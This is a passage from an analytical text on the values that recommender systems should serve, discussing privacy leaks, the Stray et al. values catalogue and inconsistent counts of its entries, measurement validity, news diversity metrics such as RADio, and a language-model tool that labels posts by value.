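The last of these is the least familiar. Suppose a bookshop's site recommends books that people at the customer's workplace are buying. In an office of four, someone who is suddenly recommended a guide to divorce law can guess that one of the other three may be getting divorced, even though the shop has not disclosed any individual's purchases.

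Differential privacy is a mathematical protection against this kind of leak. The system adds random noise to its calculations so that including or removing one person's data cannot change the probability of any result by more than a fixed factor, e^ε. If ε is 0.1, the factor is about 1.1, so someone who sees the result learns very little about whether that person's data were included. A smaller ε gives more protection but requires more noise, which tends to make the recommendations worse.

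A platform can protect privacy in one sense and not in another. It might never share a user's data but still infer an illness that the user has told nobody about. Federated algorithms reduce the raw data a company collects, but they do not by themselves stop one person's recommendations from revealing another's habits. The appendix row covers the collection, processing and dissemination of data, so someone who has not read the main text could easily overlook leaks through recommendations.

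### Means and ends

Some values on the list matter mainly because they help to secure others. Stray and colleagues take this point from medical ethics, where many writers treat respect for autonomy, beneficence (doing good for people) and justice as primary values that need no further justification. They write that privacy, agency, control, transparency, accessibility and accountability seem to "derive much of their importance" from contributing to these three.

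Their source is Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*. Canca distinguishes core principles, which express things valuable in themselves, from instrumental principles, which protect or promote the core ones. Transparency is the standard example of an instrumental principle, since nobody thinks something is valuable solely because it is transparent. When Canca's team sorted all published AI principles under the three core ones, 25 to 30 per cent fell under autonomy, 32 to 34 per cent under avoiding harm and increasing benefits, and 36 to 41 per cent under justice.

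Canca found these shares "surprisingly balanced", with similar weight on each core principle across industries and regions. The shares are weaker evidence of that weight than they look. If each listed principle counts once, a company that lists fairness and non-discrimination separately adds twice as much to the total for justice as one that lists them together, even if both care about justice equally.

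Knowing the purpose of a value changes how one judges a design. If control matters because it supports autonomy, a settings page that nobody can find achieves almost nothing, even though a company working through a checklist could count it as providing control. Similarly, a 200-page disclosure that no user, researcher or regulator can understand does little for transparency, because it helps nobody act or hold the company to account.

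The *Dynamics Guide* from AI Ethics Lab, which Canca founded, goes further and claims that a conflict between two instrumental principles is never a dilemma, because such principles are interchangeable. But they are interchangeable only when they serve the same ends about equally well. Suppose people fear that a job recommender discriminates against women. The company could explain each recommendation to the user, or it could let an outside auditor test the system in confidence. Either might be enough for justice, but only the explanation also serves an applicant's autonomy, by helping her see why she is not being shown certain jobs and what she could change.

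It is also debatable whether all six entries are merely means. Many people would say a stranger who secretly reads someone's diary has wronged the writer, even if the stranger never acts on it and is never found out. Stray and colleagues allow for this view, since they claim only that privacy and the other five derive "much" of their importance from the three principles.

The list does not mark which entries are means. Agency, which Stray and colleagues count as a means, shares a line with autonomy, which they count as an end. In other cases, one entry serves another. They write that diversity in news might serve civic participation or tolerance, both of which have close counterparts on the list. The three ends are also represented unevenly, because justice has no entry under its own name and beneficence is spread over much of the well-being theme. Adding up the entries a platform serves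 will therefore count some benefits several times.

### Why the number of values depends on who counts

Stray and colleagues aimed for a level of abstraction somewhere between a slogan and a metric, which is a broad range. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2025) divides that range into values, which are generic concepts that apply in many domains, and goals, which are intermediate objectives that put a value into practice and can be assessed with measures. In the paper's hypothetical music service, a listener's goals are enjoyment, well-being and personal development, and a songwriter's include reputation and recognition. Stray and colleagues' catalogue lists close counterparts to all of these as values.

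The values in the catalogue also differ in breadth. The entry on well-being describes a construct that "encompasses many of the values we describe here", so the list includes both well-being and several of its parts. Factual accuracy is fairly narrow by comparison.

Other lists of values also come in several sizes. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values, including security, tradition and hedonism. *SOLAR* (2025), a paper on modelling people's value conflicts, describes grouping the ten into four broader values: openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence. The 19 values in the survey of X users by Epstein and colleagues come from a later refinement of the same theory. Schwartz's groupings specify which narrow values belong to which broad one, so a reader can move between the four and the ten, but the catalogue has no rule for merging or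 splitting its entries.

Later papers consequently disagree about how many values it contains.

| What is counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Rows in the preprint's appendix and in the journal's appendix | 31 |
| Entries in the journal's main list | 32 |
| Main text of *Alexandria* | 30 |
| Appendix of *Alexandria* | 31 |
| The 2025 paper on digital archives | 36 |
| Journal list with three similar pairs merged | 29 |
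| Journal list with every name counted separately | 49 |

The figure of 30 comes from *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025), which combines the catalogue with five other lists in a tool for re-ranking X feeds. The main text gives a total of 145 values across the six lists, while the appendix gives 146, including 31 from the catalogue. The paper cites the preprint, which has 31 values, so the appendix is right and the 30 is probably a mistake.

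A second count in *Alexandria* is further off. Judging by their names, 17 of the catalogue's values are in the final library of 78, but the same appendix gives the number as ten. One of those ten, "Agreement", is not in the catalogue. The count also leaves out eight values that match catalogue entries by name, among them "Labor", "Duty" and "Transparency and explainability", which Kolluri and colleagues label as coming from a study of the Chinese platform Weibo.

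*A Multistakeholder Approach to Value-Driven Co-Design of Recommender System Evaluation Metrics* (Atzenhofer-Baumgartner, Vogeler and Kowald, 2025), a study of digital archives, attributes 36 values to the journal version without listing them. This count is harder to explain. Splitting "Agency, Autonomy, Efficacy" and "Fairness, Equality, Equity" into their parts adds two values each and gives 36, but so does splitting any four of the two-name entries. Nothing in the paper indicates that the values were split in either way, and the count may be a mistake.

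Fourteen of the 32 entries combine two or three names. Counting every name separately gives 49, if "Accuracy (Factuality)" counts as one.

One could just as easily argue for fewer values. The indicator for liberty in the appendix is "similar mechanisms as Freedom of Expression", so liberty and freedom of expression could be one entry. Connection and "Community, Belonging" also overlap, since one of the example scales for connection measures whether people feel they belong. Merging both pairs, along with control and agency, would leave 29 entries.

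Kolluri and colleagues used an explicit rule to merge values. They had a language model label posts from users' feeds for each value, and merged two values if their labels had a correlation of 0.6 or more. For instance, they dropped "Happiness" because it was so close to "Cheerful". This rule makes the number of values reproducible, but that number depends on the threshold and on what people post on X. The rule also can't identify values that should be split. The tool has a single label for "Care, compassion, empathy", so no correlation could show that posts expressing compassion differ from posts expressing empathy.

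How the list is divided into entries wouldn't matter if people used it only to prompt discussion, but it does matter if somebody gives every entry equal weight, as a simple scorecard might. Well-being, with 11 of the 32 entries, would then make up 34 per cent of the score, and safety, with one entry, 3 per cent. Stray and colleagues describe safety as protection from bullying, attacks, dehumanization and disturbing content. If each of these were a separate entry, safety would have 4 of 35 entries, or 11 per cent of the score, even though nobody had decided it was more important. Stray and colleagues do not propose such a scorecard, which is wise given how arbitrary the divisions are.

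### What is lost when values share a line

Putting several names on one line is often harmless. For example, it is hard to think of a feature that would give people more recognition but less acknowledgment, so separate entries for the two would only make the list longer. Sharing lines also meant that 22 people from different disciplines didn't have to settle old disputes about definitions, which would have been hard. But if a design could serve one of the names on a line while damaging another, grouping them hides a choice that somebody should make openly.

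"Agency, Autonomy, Efficacy" fails this test. Agency is roughly the capacity to act intentionally, autonomy is being guided by one's own aims and values, and efficacy is the ability to achieve what one sets out to do. According to the appendix, platforms should provide the capacity for intentional action (agency), help users achieve their goals (efficacy) and not manipulate them for the benefit of others (autonomy).

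Suppose a fitness app makes more money from users who train for marathons. Its recommender gradually fills their feeds with marathon runners until many of them want to run one, then guides them through an excellent training plan. They reach their goal and sincerely say that they find it easy to stick to their aims, which is almost word for word an item on the self-efficacy scale that the appendix gives as an example measure for the entry. Their efficacy has increased, but it is doubtful that they are more autonomous, because the app planted the goal for its own profit. A company that reports one result for the whole entry could present this as a success. If efficacy and autonomy were separate entries, it would at least have to address where the goal came from.

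"Fairness, Equality, Equity" also fails, because the three words can require different things even for a single group. Stray and colleagues interpret the whole entry as a "morally justifiable distribution" of benefits and harms, and add that different stakeholders want different things from the system. Creators want a fair share of exposure, for example, and users do not want worse service than other users get. This separates fairness by who is affected but does not distinguish the three words.

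Suppose a music service has one slot to fill for each of 1,000 listeners and must choose between two singers. The system estimates that the first has a relevance of 0.55 for every listener, and the second, a newcomer, 0.45. If it always picks the more relevant singer, the first gets all 1,000 slots. Equality would give each of them 500. In the research that Stray and colleagues cite, equity of attention means exposure in proportion to relevance, which gives a split of 550 to 450. But in social policy, equity often means giving more to those who start with less, and on that reading the newcomer might deserve 600. The service could adopt any of the last three rules and truthfully report that it had acted on this entry, and the singers could not tell from the report which of them the service had favoured.

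## Turning a value into a measurement

Before a recommender can act on a value such as fairness, someone has to define it in a way that can be measured. Stray and colleagues describe this as a chain of steps. A team chooses a value, defines what it means for a particular system and picks an indicator. Engineers change the ranking to improve the indicator, which changes the items people see. People engage with some of these items, and over time what they read and watch can affect outcomes such as how much they know about politics.

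A platform that values safety might define part of it as protecting users from hate speech, and choose as its indicator the share of views that go to posts its raters label as hateful. It then ranks such posts lower and hopes that users will feel less threatened. Every step can go wrong. People disagree about what counts as hate speech, and any definition has side effects. The raters may miss insults that only the targeted group would recognise. The new ranking may demote posts by people who quote abuse to complain about it. Even if the indicator improves, users may feel no safer, because the worst threats arrive in private messages.

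### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Researchers check this by asking the same person again a few weeks later, having two people rate the same item, or asking the same question in different words. A measurement is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. An article's word count, for example, is very reliable but would be a poor measure of how informative the article is.

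Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the concept in its name. For example, if a news app measures political diversity by counting the parties mentioned in a reader's top ten stories, construct validity is the degree to which that count captures political diversity. Stray and colleagues also list four narrower kinds of validity, taken from Jacobs and Wallach.

- Face validity means that the measure looks plausible. This one does, since a feed that mentions five parties sounds more diverse than a feed that mentions one.
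- Content validity means that the measure covers all the relevant parts of the concept. The count leaves out trade unions, churches and protest movements, as well as arguments within a party.
- Convergent validity means agreement with other accepted measures. The app could ask experienced editors to rate the same feeds, and see whether their ratings rise with the count.
- Discriminant validity means that the measure captures something other measures don't. A feed with ten political stories will usually mention more parties than a feed with two, so the count may mostly reflect how much political news a person gets.

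A measure can also be accurate for some people and misleading for others. If older users read more slowly, measuring satisfaction by time spent on each article will overstate theirs. People also have to accept a measure as legitimate. Even if two measures track an outcome equally well, users may trust only the one that outsiders have audited or that they helped to design. Stray and colleagues cite a service that matched supermarkets' surplus food with volunteer drivers and food banks. Representatives of the groups involved helped to define its ranking function.

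Even a good measure can become less accurate once people base decisions on it, an effect called Goodhart's law. For example, once exam results determine which pupils move up a year, teachers start teaching to the test, and the same mark no longer indicates the same level of knowledge. If the news app started promoting stories that mention several parties, publishers could add a line from each party's press office to the end of every article.

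The gap between a measure and a value can also widen without anybody gaming the system. Suppose 20 of 1,000 candidate articles offer a constructive debate. A classifier recognises 18 of them but wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, or 5 per cent. It classifies about 95 per cent of all the articles correctly, but if the app fills its feed from the 67 it flagged, nearly three quarters of what it promotes will be mistakes. Stray and colleagues therefore want teams to write down what a measure misses and keep checking it, partly by talking to users. A measure may also become outdated as what people consider important changes over the years.

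### Behaviour, surveys and human raters

The data for such measures come from three main sources. By far the most plentiful is behaviour, such as clicks and taps on a thumbs-up button, but it is sensitive to circumstances that have little to do with value. For example, the time people spend on a page can vary a lot depending on whether it was the first result they clicked. People also act on habit, or without knowing what else was available.

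Platforms can use surveys to ask users about value directly. Facebook has asked users whether particular posts were worth their time, and YouTube asks people to rate videos it recommended earlier. But a platform can survey only a small fraction of its users without annoying them. The wording also affects the answers, some people answer carelessly, and others give answers that make them look good.

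The remaining source is human annotation. Platforms pay raters to label content, and users in effect label a post when they report it. Sweden's public broadcaster asks its editors to rate each story for importance, public service value and how long it will stay relevant. Annotation is expensive, raters disagree, and some of the work may damage their mental health.

Behaviour, survey answers and raters' labels can conflict without any of them being wrong. Suppose a man watches a video of a house fire to the end, then says in a survey that it wasn't worth his time, while a rater labels it as accurate local news. His behaviour shows what held his attention, his answer gives his later judgement, and the label describes the video. Before choosing a source, a team has to decide whether the value it wants to measure is about attention, later judgement or the video itself.

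Many platforms combine behaviour with surveys. They ask a small sample of users a question, train a model to predict the answers from behaviour, and then use the model to estimate how every other user would answer about each candidate item. The estimate can be a term in the ranking formula. In the earlier example with X's August weights, a friend's holiday photo scored 0.104 and an angry political claim 0.209. Suppose a model predicts a 60 per cent chance that the user would call the photo worth their time, and a 20 per cent chance for the claim. If the platform gives this prediction a weight of 0.5, the photo's score rises to 0.404 and the claim's to 0.309, so the photo now ranks first.

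Predicting survey answers is probably the most practical way to make a large feed account for something other than engagement. Stray and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the method was common in industry but that there was essentially no public research on it. They also warn that a predicted answer is still a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what one cares about, so a platform has to keep comparing predictions with fresh answers. That comparison can miss errors if the people who answer surveys differ from those who ignore them. A satisfaction question also can't measure some values, such as accuracy, because a reader can be delighted with a false story.

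### Seven steps to a more diverse news feed

Stray and colleagues use political diversity to show how a company might build a value into a working system once someone has decided to prioritize it. In their example, the designers of a news platform want readers to understand several political perspectives and become more tolerant. The plan assumes that readers see too little political diversity and that seeing more would make them more tolerant. The evidence for both assumptions is mixed.

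1. The team researches unintended consequences. It looks at earlier attempts to create tolerance through exposure, including failures, and tests whether readers react against opposing views.
2. It develops a metric. The team wants disagreement that is constructive, so it asks raters questions such as "Does this set of articles include constructive contributions from multiple perspectives?" It then trains a model to predict their answers for new sets of articles.
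3. It considers different designs. The app could show related articles from other viewpoints below each story, or it could change the ranking. The team in the example changes the ranking.
4. It builds the change. This is harder than adding another term to the score, because diversity is a property of a set of articles. With 500 candidates, a system that rates articles one by one needs 500 scores, but there are about 246 billion billion ways to choose ten of them, so the team needs a shortcut.
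5. It evaluates the change and argues for it within the company. The team tries the new ranking on stored data, then on a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares them with users who still have the old ranking. If diversity rises but engagement falls, colleagues have to negotiate over whether the gain is worth the loss.
6. It sets up guardrails. Other teams will keep changing the app, so the company may limit how far any later change can reduce diversity.
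7. It monitors the results. The team watches for bugs and changes in behaviour, asks raters to judge new sets of articles, and uses surveys and interviews to find out whether readers are becoming more tolerant.

The process is sensible engineering, but it repeatedly substitutes one goal or measure for another. The team wants tolerance, so it aims for diversity. It measures diversity by raters' answers, and the system ranks by a model's predictions of those answers. The tests in step 5 mainly show whether predicted diversity went up and how the company's other metrics changed. The team may not learn whether readers became more tolerant until step 7, after the new ranking has reached everybody and no natural comparison group remains.

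It would be better to measure tolerance during the A/B test. Stray, Baker and colleagues did something similar when they randomly assigned people to different rankings and surveyed them about polarization. Such tests are slower and more expensive than counting clicks, because attitudes change slowly and the effects are small. But a company that skips them can complete the first six steps successfully and still be wrong about how diversity affects its readers.

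### Variety of topics and variety of viewpoints

The metric in step 2 depends on what the team means by diversity. In most research on recommenders, it means that the items on a list differ from one another. This definition suits ambiguous searches. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a search for "orange", which should return results about the colour, the fruit, the telecom company, the Dutch royal family and the river in Namibia.

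The standard formula is intra-list distance, the average difference between two items on the list:

intra-list distance = sum of the distances between all pairs of items ÷ number of pairs

The designer chooses how to measure the distance between two articles. It could be how few words they share, or it could be 0 if they have the same topic and 1 if they don't. The table shows two invented slates (short lists of recommendations) in which each story quotes one politician.

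| Position | Topic in both slates | Slate A quotes | Slate B quotes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immigration | Government | Government |
| 2 | Immigration | Government | Government |
| 3 | Taxes | Government | Opposition |
| 4 | Schools | Opposition | Opposition |

Four stories make six pairs, and only the two immigration stories share a topic. Five of the six distances are therefore 1, and both slates score 5 ÷ 6 = 0.83. But three of the four stories in Slate A give the government's view, compared with two in Slate B. The scores don't reflect this difference because the formula uses only topics. A designer could define distance by viewpoint instead, but would still have to decide what balance of viewpoints to aim for.

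Vrijenhoek and colleagues look to theories of democracy for an answer. They use four models of democracy that Natali Helberger, who co-wrote both their paper and the catalogue, had applied to news recommenders. The models differ on what citizens need from the news.

| Model of democracy | What a news recommender should do | Balance of viewpoints | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Help people follow their own interests | None required | None required |
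| Participatory | Prepare people to take an active part in society | In proportion to their share of society | Some emotion |
| Deliberative | Let people weigh opposing views | Equal shares | Calm, impartial |
| Critical | Challenge existing power | More space for those who usually go unheard | Emotional, provocative |

A feed of cat videos and celebrity news is acceptable in the liberal model if the reader freely chose it, but it is a failure in the participatory model, where citizens need to follow politics. Vrijenhoek and colleagues leave the choice of model to each media organisation, without ranking the models.

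They propose five metrics to go with the models. Calibration compares recommendations with what a person has read before, and fragmentation measures how little the news events shown to different people overlap. Activation measures how emotional the articles are. Representation covers the balance of opinions, and alternative voices covers how often people from minority groups appear. The original formulas used different scales, and most of them ignored the order of the articles. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2022), in *RADio*, replaced them with a single formula, based on a statistic called Jensen-Shannon divergence:

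divergence = √( ½ Σ P(x) log₂[P(x) ÷ M(x)] + ½ Σ Q(x) log₂[Q(x) ÷ M(x)] )

For representation, Q(x) is the share of viewpoint x in the recommendations, P(x) is its share in whatever the designer compares them with, and M(x) is the average of the two. The sums run over all viewpoints. The result is 0 if every viewpoint has the same share in both and 1 if no viewpoint appears in both.

Suppose 75 per cent of the quotations in all of that day's available articles are from the government and 25 per cent are from the opposition. The participatory model would use this split as its target, the deliberative model 50 to 50, and the critical model 25 to 75. Slate B is split 50 to 50, so its average with the participatory target is 62.5 to 37.5. The formula gives √0.049, or 0.22. The next table shows the scores for both slates against each target.

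RADio can also give more weight to stories near the top, because people are more likely to see them. The first story has a weight of 1, the second ½, the third ⅓ and the fourth ¼. The government stories at the top of Slate B then make up 72 per cent of the total weight, although they are half of the stories.

| Target (government : opposition) | Slate A | Slate B | Slate A, weighted by position | Slate B, weighted by position |
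|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participatory, 75 : 25 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Deliberative, 50 : 50 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.36 | 0.19 |
| Critical, 25 : 75 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Each score is the distance from a target, so lower is better. Without the weights, Slate A is ideal for a participatory editor and Slate B for a deliberative one. With the weights, Slate B is better for both. To judge which slate is more diverse, an editor therefore has to choose a theory of democracy and make an assumption about how far down the list people read.

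The two kinds of metric also give different results on real data. Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues (2024) calculated both for several recommenders, using six weeks of reading data from Microsoft's news site. Four neural recommenders had intra-list distances of 0.98 to 0.99, while one that promoted the most popular articles had 0.92. On representation, the popularity recommender scored 0.127, within the neural recommenders' range of 0.123 to 0.136. A newsroom that looked only at intra-list distance would single out the popularity recommender, even though its mix of politicians matched the mix in the available articles as closely as the neural recommenders' did.

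The democratic metrics also have validity problems. Under the participatory model, recommendations should reflect society, but the metric compares them with the articles available. If a newsroom hardly covers a party, a recommender that reproduces this imbalance gets a perfect score. The metric for alternative voices requires identifying members of minorities. In the test on Microsoft's data, the software counted anyone it couldn't link to a Wikipedia page as a minority member, so it would include a little-known banker but miss a famous activist from a persecuted minority. Vrijenhoek and colleagues themselves call this method oversimplified, and they had already written in 2020 that the metrics needed more work on validity.

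Researchers can also misread the direction of a score. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) notes that a RADio value is not inherently good or bad. *D-RDW* (2025), a study of a recommender designed for diversity, aimed for large divergence from its dataset because the articles did not mention parties equally often. But a slate can diverge from an unequal supply by being either more balanced or more unequal. In the example above, a slate that quoted only the government would diverge from the available articles by 0.37, compared with 0.22 for the evenly split Slate B, so aiming for large divergence would favor the slate with no opposition. Comparing each slate with an explicit target, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues did in 2020, avoids this mistake.

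### How good are the catalogue's own indicators?

For diversity, the catalogue's appendix lists only "metrics of various kinds" and user satisfaction, which leaves all these choices open. Some of its other indicators are more usable. For accuracy, Stray and colleagues suggest measuring how many recommended items contain misinformation and how much people engage with them. A platform that can identify misinformation can calculate both from its own data and can improve them by changing its ranking. Several other indicators are much weaker.

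The only example measure for safety is a sense that most people can be trusted. This has little face validity, because the entry is about systems that work without harming anyone and don't leave users feeling harassed. A woman may trust most people and still receive threats every day from a few. Trust also depends on crime, corruption and upbringing, so it could fall for reasons unrelated to any app. Asking users whether anyone has threatened them on the platform in the past month would be much closer to the definition.

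Voter turnout is a more plausible sign of civic engagement, and official records make it fairly reliable. But it covers only part of the concept, which the catalogue defines as working to improve the life of one's community, with the knowledge and skills to do so. Turnout includes people who vote every four years and do nothing else, but leaves out a 16-year-old who organises a river clean-up. Stray and colleagues partly make up for this by also listing volunteering, donations and peaceful demonstrations. Turnout also depends heavily on election law and on how close the race is. In Australia, where voting is compulsory, it is high regardless of what people see in their feeds.

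The indicator for tradition is the percentage of locally produced content. A streaming service could calculate and raise this percentage quickly, which would be harder with trust or turnout. But the indicator only measures where content was made, so a platform could easily raise it without doing more for tradition. It would count a local version of an international dating show but not a foreign documentary about the region's folk songs. It could also miss the songs that carry the traditions of a Punjabi family in Toronto, since those may come from Punjab.

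The indicator for progress is the UN's Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income for a whole country. The index is a respectable measure of development, but it is useless for evaluating a recommender because no plausible change to a feed would show up in it. Progress is also the one entry without an example design, and an indicator has nothing to evaluate if nobody can say what a platform should do differently.

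Trust, turnout and the index all describe a society, whereas the appendix is supposed to help people assess a system. An experiment can sometimes measure a system's effect on a society-level measure. For example, a platform could show a voting reminder to a random half of its users and compare turnout in the two groups. That wouldn't work for the Human Development Index, because each country has a single score that can't be split between groups of users. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that measures from social science and public policy may not apply directly to recommenders and will need refinement. For these four values, though, a team would do better to start again from the definition than to refine the existing measure.

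### Measures for a single archive

One alternative is to start by asking the people who use a particular system what a good recommendation would be for them. Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues did this in 2025 for Monasterium.net, an online archive with more than 685,000 medieval charters. They chose 25 experts from over 70 candidates and held five one-hour focus groups. The groups were for people who supply the documents, such as archivists; people who aggregate or digitise them; people who run the platform; researchers, teachers and students who use it; and publishers and others who work with the results.

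The discussions produced some answers that a general list could hardly have supplied. Many commercial recommenders treat popularity as a sign of quality, but participants across the groups rejected it. "Why do I care if the charter is trending or not?" asked one. Another thought that a document nobody had looked at for 150 years might be promising for that reason. Participants also disagreed with each other. Some wanted every collection to get equal visibility, while others wanted to highlight the best documents. One researcher wanted only the charters they were looking for, and another wanted the system to challenge researchers' assumptions.

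Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues noticed that participants kept referring to stages of research, so they organised their proposals in the same way.

| Stage of research | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Discovery | Whether a series of recommendations forms a coherent path; how recommendations are spread across archives, periods and types of document |
| Interaction | How well recommendations fit a person's expertise and current question; whether user controls improve the results |
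| Integration | Relevance, adjusted for how well each collection is catalogued; help in finding connections between documents |
| Impact | Whether recommended documents end up in publications or teaching; how well the system serves the different groups |

These measures are much closer to the archive's purpose than clicks would be. If a historian finds a charter through a recommendation and cites it in a book three years later, the citation is strong evidence that the recommendation was useful. But it comes too late for an engineer who needs to know whether last week's change worked.

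The proposals outline metrics but don't give finished formulas, and nobody had yet implemented or validated them. Some bring back questions that the focus groups had left unresolved. Measuring how well the system serves all the groups requires deciding how much weight each group gets, and measuring whether recommendations represent the collections fairly requires choosing a target. Like a news editor, someone has to choose between proportional and equal shares. One participant observed that matching the archive's holdings, a seemingly neutral target, perpetuates the interests of scholars from the 19th and early 20th centuries, who influenced what is available today.

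Atzenhofer-Baumgartner and colleagues cite the catalogue to support the claim that many values lack established measures and must be operationalized separately for each domain. Their own results support this. At Monasterium.net, diversity concerns archives and centuries rather than political parties, and a useful recommendation may be one that provides a footnote. The catalogue could have prompted the archive's staff to think about both values, but they would still have needed the focus groups to find out what to measure. The researchers admit that the groups under-represented non-experts, so a schoolteacher or an amateur genealogist might have wanted something different.

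### What researchers still measure

Most academic work on recommenders has not yet turned values into measurements. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that the field is still preoccupied with predictive accuracy. In a typical test, researchers take a stored record of what people clicked or rated, hide part of it, and check how well a system predicts the hidden part. They can do this in an afternoon without involving users, and can compare the resulting score with other researchers' scores.

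A basic flaw of the method is that it rewards a system for finding items that people found anyway. Suppose a reader clicked on a mediocre article about pensions because the site never showed her an excellent one. A system that recommends the excellent article gets no credit, while one that recommends the mediocre article counts as accurate. Said and colleagues point out that statistical corrections for what the old system showed can't solve this, because there is no record of how people would have responded to items they never saw.

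They cite a review of research on evaluation from 2017 to 2022, in which 32 per cent of papers used a single metric and over 70 per cent used three or fewer. Few papers measured diversity, novelty or fairness. The paper is openly a provocation, and Ekstrand also co-wrote the catalogue, so its tone and conclusion are unsurprising. The figures are a few years old, but they come from papers specifically about evaluation, where one would expect more care than usual.

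News recommendation may be moving faster. *D-RDW* reports RADio scores, intra-list distance and energy use alongside a measure of predictive accuracy, but it calculates these from a stored dataset, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues did with Microsoft's. Such calculations can show that the articles in a list quote more parties, but it takes a study with readers to find out whether they become better informed or more tolerant.

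## Which values can be detected in a single post

Most ranking formulas score posts one at a time. If a value shows in the content of a single post, a classifier can detect it, and the platform can add the classifier's output to the score as another term. Kolluri and colleagues call such values post-level. A value that shows only across a whole feed, or in a platform's settings, is much harder to build into the formula.

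Their browser extension, Alexandria, is a good test of how many listed values can be detected in a single post, because the team had to turn each value into a label for posts on X. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, rates each post on the values the user has picked, giving 0 if a value is absent, 1 if it is weakly present and 2 if it is strongly present. The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the extension multiplies each rating by its weight and adds up the results. If someone sets compassion at 0.5 and humour at −0.3, a post with strong compassion and weak humour scores 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.7.

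### Three filters

The team pooled values from the 2022 catalogue, three classic works of social science, and two studies of what people value on Reddit and on Weibo. Two researchers separately applied three criteria to every value, then met to resolve their disagreements.

- The value must concern the content of a post. "Control over your recommender" fails because it describes the platform.
- A reader must be able to identify the value from one post. "Diversity of content" fails because one post can't be diverse on its own.
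- The label must not depend heavily on personal taste. "Personal preferences" fails, and ordinary personalization already deals with those.

The filters left 111 values, and merging similar ones left 78.

| Source | Values at the start | After the filters | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rokeach's value survey | 36 | 32 | 22 |
| Hofstede's cultural dimensions | 14 | 14 | 13 |
| Maslow's hierarchy of needs | 8 | 8 | 4 |
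| Study of Weibo | 28 | 24 | 23 |
| 2022 catalogue | 31 | 24 | 10 |
| Study of Reddit | 29 | 9 | 6 |
| **Total** | **146** | **111** | **78** |

At the first stage, 54 of the 58 values in the three classic lists passed, while 20 of the 29 in the Reddit list failed. The Reddit list came from asking 212 members what they valued in their communities. People who use a platform evidently care about many things that no single post can show, such as the size of the community, which was one of the values that failed.

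Of the catalogue's 31 entries, 24 passed the filters. Matching by name puts 17 of the 31 in the final library, whereas the appendix counts ten. The missing 14 are control, agency, privacy, safety, accountability, accessibility, fairness, liberty, freedom of expression, well-being, physical health, recognition, connection and community. The appendix tables do not show which of these the filters removed and which were lost in merging.

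### Old names with new definitions

The final library includes both transparency and diversity, although they look like values that the filters should have removed. Their definitions in the library concern content. Kolluri and colleagues define transparency as "providing clear and truthful information about systems", so a post in which a city council explains its new parking permits would fit. A platform could fill a feed with such posts without telling users how it chose them.

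The team redefined diversity as "appreciating and respecting cultural differences". Fifty posts by one author praising multiculturalism would all score highly, even though a feed made up of them would be very uniform. The team wanted to preserve the original meanings of the values, but in these two cases it kept little more than the names.

The appendix gives accuracy as an example of a value the team dropped, because checking facts requires information from outside the post. Yet accuracy is in the final library, and nearly half of the people who tried the full version used it. The reason for dropping it was sound. A language model can catch some falsehoods using facts from its training, but it can't determine from the text alone whether somebody made up an account of last night's council meeting. An invented quotation may even make the false account look more careful than a true one.

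### Merging values that occur together

To find overlapping values, the team had the model label about 480 posts from each of 100 users' feeds. When the labels for two values had a correlation of 0.6 or more, the team kept the first value and dropped the second.

Two values with a correlation of 0.6 can still often appear separately. If each value appears in 100 out of 1,000 posts, a correlation of 0.6 means that 64 posts express both, 36 express only the first and 36 express only the second. The rule would still drop one of the values. The labels also come from a model, so a high correlation could mean either that people tend to express the two values together or that the model can't distinguish them.

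The result can also depend on the order of comparison. Suppose that well-being has a correlation of 0.65 with both mental health and physical health, but that those two have a correlation of only 0.4 with each other. (The names are from the catalogue and the numbers are invented.)

| Order | First comparison | Second comparison | Values left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health, well-being, physical health | Mental health replaces well-being (0.65) | Mental and physical health both stay (0.4) | Mental health, physical health |
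| Well-being, mental health, physical health | Well-being replaces mental health (0.65) | Well-being replaces physical health (0.65) | Well-being |

With the second order, a user can no longer ask for posts about exercise without also asking for posts about anxiety, even though the posts and the values are the same. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may merge values that some people consider distinct, but they accepted that risk because a shorter list is easier to use. They suggest that people could review the mergers by hand.

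### How well the labels match people's judgement

The team checked the model's labels for 12 values, two from each source. For each value, it took 30 posts, split evenly between those where the model had labelled the value absent, weak and strong. Five people in the US rated every post on the same scale, and the team treated their average, rounded to a whole number, as the correct label.

In 81.2 per cent of cases, the model agreed with the raters on whether a value was present. Its average error was 0.45 on the scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.61 for a single annotator measured against the other four. The table shows the three values that are also in the catalogue, along with the highest and lowest results.

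| Value | Agreement on presence | Model's average error | Single annotator's average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and physiological needs | 100.0% | 0.28 | 0.57 |
| Care, compassion, empathy | 87.1% | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| Diversity (respect for cultural differences) | 80.0% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Knowledge, informativeness | 73.3% | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Restraint | 68.8% | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| **Average of all 12** | **81.2%** | **0.45** | **0.61** |

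The figure of 81.2 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because so many posts in the sample expressed the value that labelling every post as expressing it would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. This baseline can be calculated from the error rates in the appendix.

The balanced sample also gives little information about how many posts the model misses. Suppose the model labels 50 posts in a feed of 1,000 as compassionate and 950 as not. If people check ten of the 950 and see compassion in one, the same rate across all 950 would mean the model missed 95 compassionate posts, more than the 50 it labeled.

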